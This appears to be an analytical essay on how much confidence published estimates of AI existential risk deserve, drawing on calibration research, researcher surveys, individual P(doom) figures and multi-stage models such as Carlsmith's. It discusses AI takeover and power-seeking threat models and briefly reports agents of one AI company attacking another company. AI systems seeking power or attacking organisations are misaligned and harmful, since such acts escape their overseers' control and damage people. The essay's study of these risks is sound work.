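*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how physicists also had to replace their arguments that colliders wouldn't create a dangerous black hole. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider could, under certain assumptions. In 2003 a group at CERN, the laboratory building the collider, concluded that any black holes would evaporate at once. The following year, a pioneer of the theory that black holes evaporate cast doubt on it. CERN then commissioned a new analysis, published in 2008, that relies partly on observations of dense stars.

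Johnson, a lawyer, thinks this pattern could be a sign that the physicists had settled on their answer in advance. He quotes a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports and called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". The conclusion may still be true, but if people will keep producing new arguments for safety whether or not the machine is safe, another argument is weak evidence that it is.

Repeated review doesn't always catch mistakes. One of the Large Hadron Collider's magnets exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had missed a simple balance of forces, a mistake that nobody caught in four engineering reviews.

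Between 1999 and 2003, physicists made four arguments that particle colliders were safe, based on the Moon, exploding stars, the energy needed to make a black hole, and black hole evaporation. Critics found a serious gap in each argument or raised real doubts about it, a far worse record than one failure in 1,000. But four arguments are a tiny sample, and people examined them unusually closely because so much was at stake. Later theory contradicted only the conclusion about energy, and none of the gaps revealed an actual danger.

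### Failed reassurances and failed alarms

Some very low risk estimates have been followed by well-known disasters. Plous notes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA officially estimated one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches of the space shuttle. *Challenger* exploded on the shuttle's 25th mission. If NASA had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle that early would have been about one in 4,000. Plous also quotes the Ukrainian power minister, who said two months before the Chernobyl accident that the odds of a meltdown were "one in 10,000 years". People remember these estimates because accidents followed, and tend to forget similar ones about reactors that are still running, so these examples don't show how often such estimates are wrong.

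A precise figure may have no risk model behind it. During the Second World War, scientists on the American atomic bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said afterwards that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no such number in the scientists' analysis, so he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up, and said that it was far too high.

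Confident predictions of disaster have failed as well. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines that decade killed far fewer. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that transformative nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of atoms) would probably arrive by 2010 and would cause human extinction by default.

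The failure of every past prediction of human extinction tells us very little by itself about how good the forecasters were, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Tegmark and Bostrom made the same point about the Moon.

The selection problem doesn't apply to every failed alarm. A famine that killed hundreds of millions of people would have left billions to write about it, so Ehrlich's mistake counts in full. Part of Yudkowsky's forecast can also be checked, because people could have seen transformative nanotechnology arrive before it killed anyone, and it didn't arrive. A fair assessment of the record therefore uses the predictions that survivors could have seen come true, including the intermediate steps in forecasts of extinction.

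People sometimes prevent a predicted disaster by acting on the warning, in which case the argument behind the prediction may still have been sound. Ehrlich can't use that defence, because he said it was too late to act. Yudkowsky and Soares could use it if governments stopped anyone from building superintelligence, because their claim is about what happens if somebody builds it.

### How often near-certain judgments are false

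To measure how often confident estimates turn out wrong, researchers need many judgments of the same kind with known answers. They can then check whether people are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Researchers can't calculate an error rate from famous failures, because nobody collected the successes alongside them.

Physicists report a measurement with an error bar, which shows how far off they think it could be. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, looked back at measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and found that the error bars were consistently too small. They counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of an error bar) from the old one. If the error bars were right, this would happen about 2% of the time.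 Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time.

Expectations can also make results agree too closely. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes measurements of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, for which physicists knew in advance that the answer should be one. Henrion and Fischhoff found that the results clustered around one so tightly that the chance of this happening by luck was only one in 200. Presumably, physicists who got the expected answer stopped looking for mistakes. Agreement among experts is therefore weaker evidence that they are right when they all knew what answer to expect.

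Measurements in many fields disagree far more often than their stated errors imply. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity in a set of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. If scientists had judged their errors correctly, and the errors had followed a bell curve, two measurements would differ by more than five standard deviations about six times in ten million. They did so 2% of the time in medicine and 7.8% for physical constants. The rate was 12% when several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing what answer to expect. Either measurement in a pair could be the wrong one, so the failure rate for a single measurement is perhaps half as high.

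Many of these errors came from factors nobody had thought to include. At one CERN collider, physicists took years to discover that electric current leaking from nearby railway lines was disturbing their magnets. Repeated checking seems to help. Bailey found far fewer extreme disagreements among the six most experienced national laboratories when they measured physical standards such as length and mass. The same laboratories did no better than others at chemical analysis, so their reliability depended on the method rather than the institution.

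Forecasts have a worse record than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a curve that fits past errors better than the bell curve. With correct error bars, about 5% of results should fall more than two standard deviations from the estimate. Their curve puts the figure at about 25% for physical measurements and nearly 50% for projections of population and energy use. The energy figure is rough because the forecasters gave low and high values without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them, so the analysts had to assume 68%. Still, an argument about what superintelligence will do resembles a long-range energy projection more than a measurement of the speed of light.

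In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They gave over 60,000 estimates of the chances that various statements were true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that they considered 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those that they considered 95% likely were true 62% of the time. Most of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

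Friedman asked mostly about current facts, and the officials answered quickly, so their answers reflect intuition rather than careful analysis. However, they were similarly overconfident on the questions about the future. Members of the public did much better in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament for forecasting world events. Events they considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

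The share of confident judgments that turn out false is lower than 1 − r, because bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Suppose that a forecaster's reasoning is sound with probability r, that sound reasoning makes a 95% forecast come true 95% of the time, and that failed reasoning is no better than a coin toss. The tournament's result then gives

0.95r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.85

so r is about 78%, and the chance of failure is about 22%, even though only 15% of the forecasts were wrong. The same sum for Friedman's officials gives a chance of failure of about 73%. The coin toss is a reasonable assumption for a quiz of true and false statements. It isn't one for AI catastrophe, where the fallback estimate could be far from 50%.

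Friedman also found that the officials were more overconfident about statements they thought likely than about those they thought unlikely. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 33 percentage points less often than they expected, while statements they gave a 10% chance were true 22 points more often. People seem more prone to believing false statements than to rejecting true ones. This could be a reason to discount near-certainty of doom more than near-certainty of safety if people ask themselves whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But if they ask whether humans will keep control of AI, the same bias could make them too sure of safety.

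Some forecasters are not overconfident. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to practice on large numbers of similar events with quick feedback. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. He also found that officials who spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been did better than those who hadn't, averaging 0.274 compared with 0.291 on a scale where lower is better. Both groups still did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. People who forecast AI catastrophe can also read about overconfidence, but they can't practice on many similar events with quick feedback.

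### Why averaged forecasts can be too cautious

Averages of many people's forecasts, by contrast, are often too moderate. Baron and colleagues found in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that moving such averages closer to 0 or 1 makes them more accurate. This seems to conflict with the case for moderate estimates.

One of their reasons is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence justifies 98%, a careless forecaster can be too low by 50 points but too high by only two, so random mistakes pull the average forecast toward the middle. The median (the forecast with as many above it as below) doesn't have this problem.

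The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. If three people start at even odds and each has an independent piece of evidence that triples the odds of an event, each will say 75%, and so their average will be 75%. But someone who had all three pieces would triple the odds three times, to 27 to 1, or about 96%. The average is too cautious because it reflects the strength of only one piece of evidence.

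This works only when the evidence is separate. If all three people had read the same report, 75% would be right, and pushing it to 96% would count the report three times. People who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe mostly read the same arguments and watch the same AI systems, so they have much less separate evidence to combine. If they also share a mistaken assumption, averaging their estimates won't remove it, and making the average more extreme would increase its effect.

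The starting estimate also matters. Suppose the three forecasters begin at 1% rather than at even odds, and each has separate evidence that triples the odds of catastrophe. Each then estimates about 3%. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would estimate about 21%, so the average should move up, toward 50%. Pushing the average away from 50% has worked for forecasts of elections and wars, but here it would move the estimate in the wrong direction. Researchers can use past results to decide how far to push those forecasts, but there are no past results for AI catastrophe.

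Baron and colleagues' finding therefore gives little support to an extreme estimate from one person using one risk model. It could justify making a group's estimate more extreme if the members relied on separate evidence and their starting probabilities were known.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters do have a record on how fast AI systems improve, and it includes mistakes in both directions. In 2022, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said recent results on standard tests of AI systems suggested that the median expert on its newer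 panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake, predicting faster AI progress than occurred. In April 2025 this small research group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the progress it could measure had run at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

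A scenario describes only one of many possible paths, so a miss is less of a failure for a scenario than for a median forecast. But the two results together rule out simply shortening or lengthening everyone's timelines, because the Olympiad result alone would be a reason to shorten them and the *AI 2027* result alone would be a reason to lengthen them.

These errors matter most to risk models that depend on how fast AI progresses. A low estimate that assumes developers will have decades to work on safety lost some support when AI progressed faster than experts forecast. An estimate of near-certain catastrophe by a given date also lost some support if it assumed *AI 2027*'s pace. The errors hardly affect LeCun's claim that hard-wired guardrails will hold or Yudkowsky's claim that trained goals will stop mattering, because counting how many problems an AI system solves can't settle either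 claim.

### A range for the chance of failure

For a new and untested argument about superintelligence, a chance of failure below 1% is very hard to defend. The adjusted retraction rate is up to 1% even for peer-reviewed papers on established subjects. Measurements of physical constants go badly wrong several percent of the time, even though physicists can repeat them. Confident forecasts in the tournament failed about 22% of the time, and critics found problems with all four of the early collider arguments. For an argument about superintelligence, a 10% to 50% chance of failure seems reasonable.

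With a fallback estimate of 10%, a 10% chance of failure puts the floor at 1% and the ceiling at 91%. A 50% chance of failure puts them at 5% and 55%. LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 99.5% fall outside both ranges. LeCun could defend his number with a much lower fallback estimate, and Yudkowsky his with a much higher one, but the evidence on error rates doesn't show which fallback estimate to choose.

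The range is weakly supported because it comes from cases that may not resemble AI. Someone who thinks LeCun's argument is like a well-tested engineering rule could put its chance of failure below 10%, while someone who thinks any long chain of reasoning about an unbuilt machine is close to worthless could put it well above 50%. The records also measure different things. A retraction means a paper was flawed, a bad error bar means a number was off, and a false answer in Friedman's survey may mean only that an official was guessing.

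Friedman's officials and the tournament's forecasters were also stating their own beliefs rather than the output of a risk model. They were free to allow for their own mistakes, and they were still too confident. A reader may therefore have some reason to discount even a P(doom) that already allows for model error. The reader would be judging the forecaster's habits rather than the risk model, and shouldn't use the same evidence twice.

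## Published estimates and which extremes they occupy

LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates are both unusual. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, half of the answers were between 1% and 25%. Whether these moderate-sounding estimates leave enough room for error depends on the fallback estimate, as it does for the extreme ones.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and ran the third survey in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future advances in AI are to cause, at any time in the future, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the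 human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

The mean was over three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers, which raise a mean a lot but hardly affect a median. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but someone who suspects the highest answers are careless would prefer the median.

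AI Impacts varied the question to see whether the wording mattered. Each respondent got one of three versions at random, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the median for each as 5% or 10%. One version covered only the next 100 years, and some reports give its mean, 14.4%, as the result of the whole survey. Another covered only catastrophes caused by people failing to control AI. Its median was 10%, although such catastrophes can't be more likely than AI catastrophes in general, for which the median was 5%. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual respondent was inconsistent, but researchers apparently can't distinguish 5% from 10% very reliably.

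The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The median answer to the question without a time limit was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything.

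The median doubled in 14 months, but opinion probably changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In the later survey, 51% did, with the three wordings combined. The mean, which doesn't jump like this, rose by only about two percentage points.

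Neither survey necessarily represents the field. For the later one, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers. About a tenth replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer than others. But the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences that AI Impacts drew on. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out, and they can't reflect the events of 2026, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on another AI company, Hugging Face.

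Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea. The objection has some merit. In a different study, more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. But Portfolio points out that the two results don't conflict, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about problems they see every day.

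### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts read background material, debated one another and estimated the chances of several disasters. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

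Estimates varied far more within each group than between the two groups' medians. Some of the 88 superforecasters answered exactly zero, and among the rest the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near-certainty.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, most of which didn't have a correct probability very close to 0% or 100%. Checking the accuracy of their one-in-a-million predictions would require millions of such predictions.

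In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off, including on the Mathematical Olympiad. The participants who had forecast the near term well did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than those who had forecast it badly, so the scores are little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. This isn't very surprising, because two people can agree about which problems AI systems will solve by 2025 and still disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

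The institute also found that the form of the answer can affect estimates more than who gives them. When it asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who had to answer in the form "one in so many", after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median below one in ten million. Most people rarely use percentages below 1%, so some may say 5% when they mean "very unlikely".

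This is a problem for anyone who needs a fallback estimate, because they have to get it from the same sort of intuition, and the limits on their final estimate scale with the fallback. The experts and superforecasters were more used to small probabilities than the public, but were presumably still susceptible to the effect.

### Who answers, and what they are asked about

Groups that already take an interest in AI risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the study of such risks, gave a median chance of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The event's organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to AI Impacts' question, which may have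 raised the answers, but people who choose to attend such an event are also more likely than most to fear extinction.

The general public includes many people at both extremes. In September 2026, Public First polled over two thousand people in each of six countries for Politico, asking whether AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% agreed that it almost certainly would, while 22% to 33%, depending on the country, saw a very low risk or none. Respondents who chose "almost certainly" probably hadn't considered whether they meant 90% or 99.9%.

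*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their answer matches the latest median among surveyed researchers, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence, because language models learn from text that people wrote, including text about these surveys.

Estimates of 10% also refer to very different outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, unless developers add more safeguards. They counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. A bad enough software failure could cost that much without killing anybody, so we can infer almost nothing about extinction from their estimate.

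### Estimates by individuals

People who state a P(doom) each choose which question they are answering, so their numbers are even harder to compare than those from surveys. The table lists some prominent estimates, with the outcome, period and condition where the person made them clear.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition | When given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | 0% | Unspecified | None | None | 2024 |
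| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity | None | None | 2024 |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Human extinction | Next decade | None | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None | None | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | September 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | "We all die" | None | If superintelligence is built | October 2026 |
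| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | September 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Everyone dies | None | If anyone builds superhuman AI | 2025 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% to 99.999999% | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | None | Undated |

Andreessen, a venture capitalist, presumably uses 0% to mean that the risk is too small to bother with. Taken literally, 0% is the most extreme estimate in the table, because no evidence could raise it. LeCun says AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid is, which would put the chance this century below about one in a million.

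Like Shendruk, the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens the ten-year period in Hubinger's estimate. It gives the period as "this decade", which has only about three years left, although the body of the article has it right.

Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than humans. Later that month he clarified that this assumed somebody builds superintelligence, so his overall estimate may be lower. Williams, who works at OpenAI, gives both a short period and a condition, but his 70% figure is second-hand. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says only that he "reportedly" gave it.

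Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called his own figure of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He meant that nobody should accept a risk that large, not that the figure was mistaken. He and Irving appear in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't a representative sample.

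Some statements contain no number. In September 2026, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Readers could take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 30%. Other estimates fall between the groups in the table, such as the 2.6% that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reaches by multiplying the chances of several stages.

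### How much error each estimate leaves room for

The inverted formula gives the highest probability that someone with a final estimate P can assign to their risk model having failed. This limit is P / f if P is below the fallback estimate f, and (1 − P) / (1 − f) if P is above it. The table shows the limits for four fallback estimates.

| Final estimate | f = 0.1% | f = 5% | f = 50% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
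| 0.01% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 0.38% | Almost 100% | 7.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 56% |
| 95% | 5% | 5.3% | 10% | 50% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 95 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million |

To end up at 0.01%, someone who would put catastrophe at 5% if their argument failed must be at least 99.8% sure that the argument is sound. That is more confidence than most published science deserves. If they would put catastrophe at only 0.1% if it failed, they can allow a 10% chance of failure, which is at the bottom of the reasonable range. LeCun's number is therefore defensible only for someone who would think catastrophe very unlikely even if hard-wired guardrails didn't work.

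The first two columns hardly differ for high estimates, because fallback estimates of 0.1% and 5% both mean humanity very likely survives if the argument for doom fails. Even a fallback estimate of 50% only about doubles the chance of failure that a high final estimate allows. With that fallback, a final estimate of 95% allows a 10% chance that the argument fails, 99.5% allows 1%, and 99.9% allows 0.2%. The top of Yampolskiy's range allows one in 50 million, and it's hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an argument about a machine that doesn't exist.

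If an argument has a 10% chance of failing, a low estimate based on it can account for that chance only if catastrophe would seem at most ten times as likely once the argument had failed, and a high estimate only if survival would. LeCun's 0.01% therefore requires a fallback estimate, the one he would hold if his argument failed, of at most 0.1%. Yudkowsky's 95% requires a fallback of at least 50%, his 99.5% at least 95%, and the bottom of Yampolskiy's range at least 99%. Yudkowsky could meet this condition if he had several independent arguments for doom, but probably not if they all depend on trained goals ceasing to matter.

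The fallback estimate must assume the same conditions as the final estimate. Yudkowsky's 95% assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI, so a critic can't test it against a fallback estimate that includes the chance that nobody does. Suppose the critic's overall fallback estimate is 5%, and they think superhuman AI has a 50% chance of being built and see no danger without it. Their fallback estimate if it is built is then 10%. Using 10% instead of 5% raises the room for error in Yudkowsky's estimate only from 5.3% to 5.6%. The change matters more for low estimates, and would halve the room for error at 0.01% if that estimate also assumed superhuman AI.

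Estimates between 10% and 50% pass this test easily in most columns. A person at 10% can allow a 95% chance of failure if their fallback estimate is 5%, or a 20% chance if the fallback is 50%. Passing doesn't make 10% correct, because model uncertainty rules out very little in the middle of the range. People at 10% and 50% have to settle their disagreement by arguing about AI.

### Low estimates that are more extreme than high ones

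On a log-odds scale, 5% and 95% are equally far from even odds. The median researcher's estimate of 5% in 2023 was therefore as extreme as an estimate of 95%, though it sounds less so. A quarter of the researchers in the later survey said 1% or less, which is at least as far from even odds as 99%.

The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or odds of about 262 to one against. Yudkowsky gave the New York Times an estimate of 99.5%, or odds of 199 to one in favour. The median superforecaster is therefore further from even odds than the best-known pessimist in the field. LeCun's estimate is also further from even odds than the lower end of Yampolskiy's range, which is 999 to one in favour.

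The low estimates may still be right. An insurer might give a particular house one chance in 300 of burning down this year, which is also further from even odds than 99.5%. That isn't overconfident, because few houses burn down in a given year. Extinction by 2100 is a very specific outcome, so it's natural to start well below even odds there too.

An insurer can base a low estimate on records of fires, but superforecasters have no such records for superintelligence. Whether their 0.38% estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is too low depends on what they would believe if their reasons for it were wrong. If they would adopt the 3% estimate of the experts they had debated, they can allow at most a 13% chance that their reasons are wrong, which is reasonable. If they would adopt the 10% from AI Impacts' latest survey, they can allow only about 4%, which is probably too little.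 However, the AI Impacts question sets no time limit and also counts disempowerment, so part of that 10% may have nothing to do with extinction by 2100.

### Estimates that already allow for disagreement

Hinton's two estimates from 2024, above 50% based on his own impression and 10–20% after accounting for other people's views, roughly indicate how much weight he gives his own view. Suppose his own estimate was exactly 50%, his final estimate was 15%, and the other people's estimates averaged 5%. Then he gave his own view a weight of about 22%, as if he were one of four or five equally good judges. If the others averaged 10%, the weight was 12.5%, as if he were one of eight.

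With a fallback estimate of 5%, Hinton's 50% is compatible with up to a 53% chance that his argument is wrong, and his 15% with up to an 89% chance. He therefore didn't have to move from 50% to 15% just because his argument might be wrong. He moved because other people disagree with him, and someone who respected those people less could reasonably stay near 50%.

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times reports. The new figure covers only extinction within ten years, and he was judging whether someone else's number was reasonable, which isn't quite the same as giving his own. The lower number therefore doesn't mean that he has become more optimistic.

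Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, gave a range of 10–90% in 2023. It isn't obvious what such a range means. A pollster who estimates a candidate's vote share at 47–53% expects the true share to lie in that range. But AI will either cause a catastrophe or not, and no later count will show that the chance was 30%.

Leike's range could mean that he expected to move towards 10% or 90% as he learned more. Suppose there are two bags of balls, one with 10% red balls and the other with 90%. If somebody picks a bag at random and draws a ball, the chance that it is red is 50%, even though anyone who knew which bag it came from would say 10% or 90%. If the first bag were three times as likely to be picked as the second, the chance would be 30%. Leike would still need a single number to make decisions, and we can't work out that number from the range alone.

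The range of probabilities someone considers plausible affects how much their estimate should change with new evidence. Suppose one bag has 90% red balls and another has 10%, and someone draws a red ball from a bag chosen at random, then puts it back. The bag is now 90% likely to be the mostly red one, so the chance of drawing another red ball rises from 50% to 82%. Someone who knew from the start that the bag was half red would stay at 50%. Similarly, two people who give the same probability of AI catastrophe can revise it by very different amounts after the same news.

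A range can also mean that the chance depends on what people do, for instance 10% if governments regulate AI well and 90% if they don't, or it can be a polite refusal to answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes asking each language model for a 90% interval around its probability, and those intervals can be read in the same ways.

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, used the same two numbers for a different purpose, to mark which estimates he considered reasonable. In 2022 he wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. His own estimate could have been 20% or 60%. He was also assuming that developers build transformative AI very soon, and he was writing about takeover, which people might survive.

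Karnofsky's limits follow from the formula if the fallback estimate is 50% and the chance of failure is at least 20%. With a fallback estimate of 5% and the same chance of failure, the limits would be 1% and 81%. More doubt about the argument would not raise the lower limit back to 10%, because the lower limit can never exceed the fallback estimate. Anyone who rejects estimates below 10% on grounds of model uncertainty must therefore think that catastrophe would be at least 10% likely even if the argument for safety had failed. That is plausible for a takeover by powerful AI that arrives before anyone is ready for it. It is much less obvious for human extinction by 2100 if the estimate doesn't assume that anyone builds such a system.

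## Estimates built by multiplying stages

A person can reach a very low estimate of AI catastrophe without being very sure of anything, by listing the steps that would all have to happen, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying. The product is a stage estimate. Doubt about a whole risk model pulls a low estimate up toward the fallback estimate, but expressing doubt by giving every step a 50% probability pushes the product toward zero.

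### How the multiplication works

If a catastrophe requires three events, A, B and C, the probability that all three happen is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "if". The formula holds whether or not the events affect one another, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. The hard part is supplying the numbers. To estimate the last one, a person has to imagine a world in which A and B have already happened, and if they thought A and B unlikely, that world is quite different from the one they believe they live in.

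Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set the pattern for stage estimates of AI catastrophe. He considered six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research and strategy.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
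4. Some of the systems people deploy will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

He gave these claims 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Small changes to six numbers can double their product. Changing each 65% in Carlsmith's list to 75%, the 80% to 92%, and each 40% to 46% raises the product from about 5% to about 10%. Few people could explain why they had chosen 40% rather than 46% for a claim about the 2060s. Carlsmith called the 5% highly unstable and said he cared more about laying out the argument than about the number.

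The number of steps matters too. The table shows the product when every step has the same probability.

| Probability of each step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who has no idea how likely the stages are and assigns 50% to each gets a 25% chance of catastrophe if the argument has two stages and 0.1% if it has ten, though they know equally little in both cases. High estimates are hard to reach this way, since a 95% chance of catastrophe from five stages requires about 99% on each.

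### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

In 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and explained why he thought catastrophe was much less likely than they did. He listed five things that could prevent it. Max Harms, who researches alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long reply after checking with him what each one meant.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
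|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods in time, and developers use them | 70% | 30% |
| People catch dangerous systems early and ban them | 60% | 40% |
| Even a superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Each row assumes that everything above it has failed. Catastrophe happens only if all five fail, so its probability is

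0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog still calls a 2.6% risk insane and thinks the world should do much more about it. That figure covers only AI that acts against its makers' wishes. He puts the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%, so his estimate for both kinds of AI catastrophe together is a little over 10%.

None of his five numbers is extreme, and some are well above 50%. But a person who knew nothing about AI and put 50% for every stage would get 3.1%, which is almost the same as his total. This doesn't make his estimate wrong, since he has reasons for each number, but the low total comes as much from the number of stages as from his beliefs about AI.

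### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for arguments that make something look improbable by splitting it into many steps. Harms quotes his account of the three mistakes behind it. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also choose middling probabilities out of habit, so a long enough list of steps makes anything look unlikely. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog makes all three mistakes.

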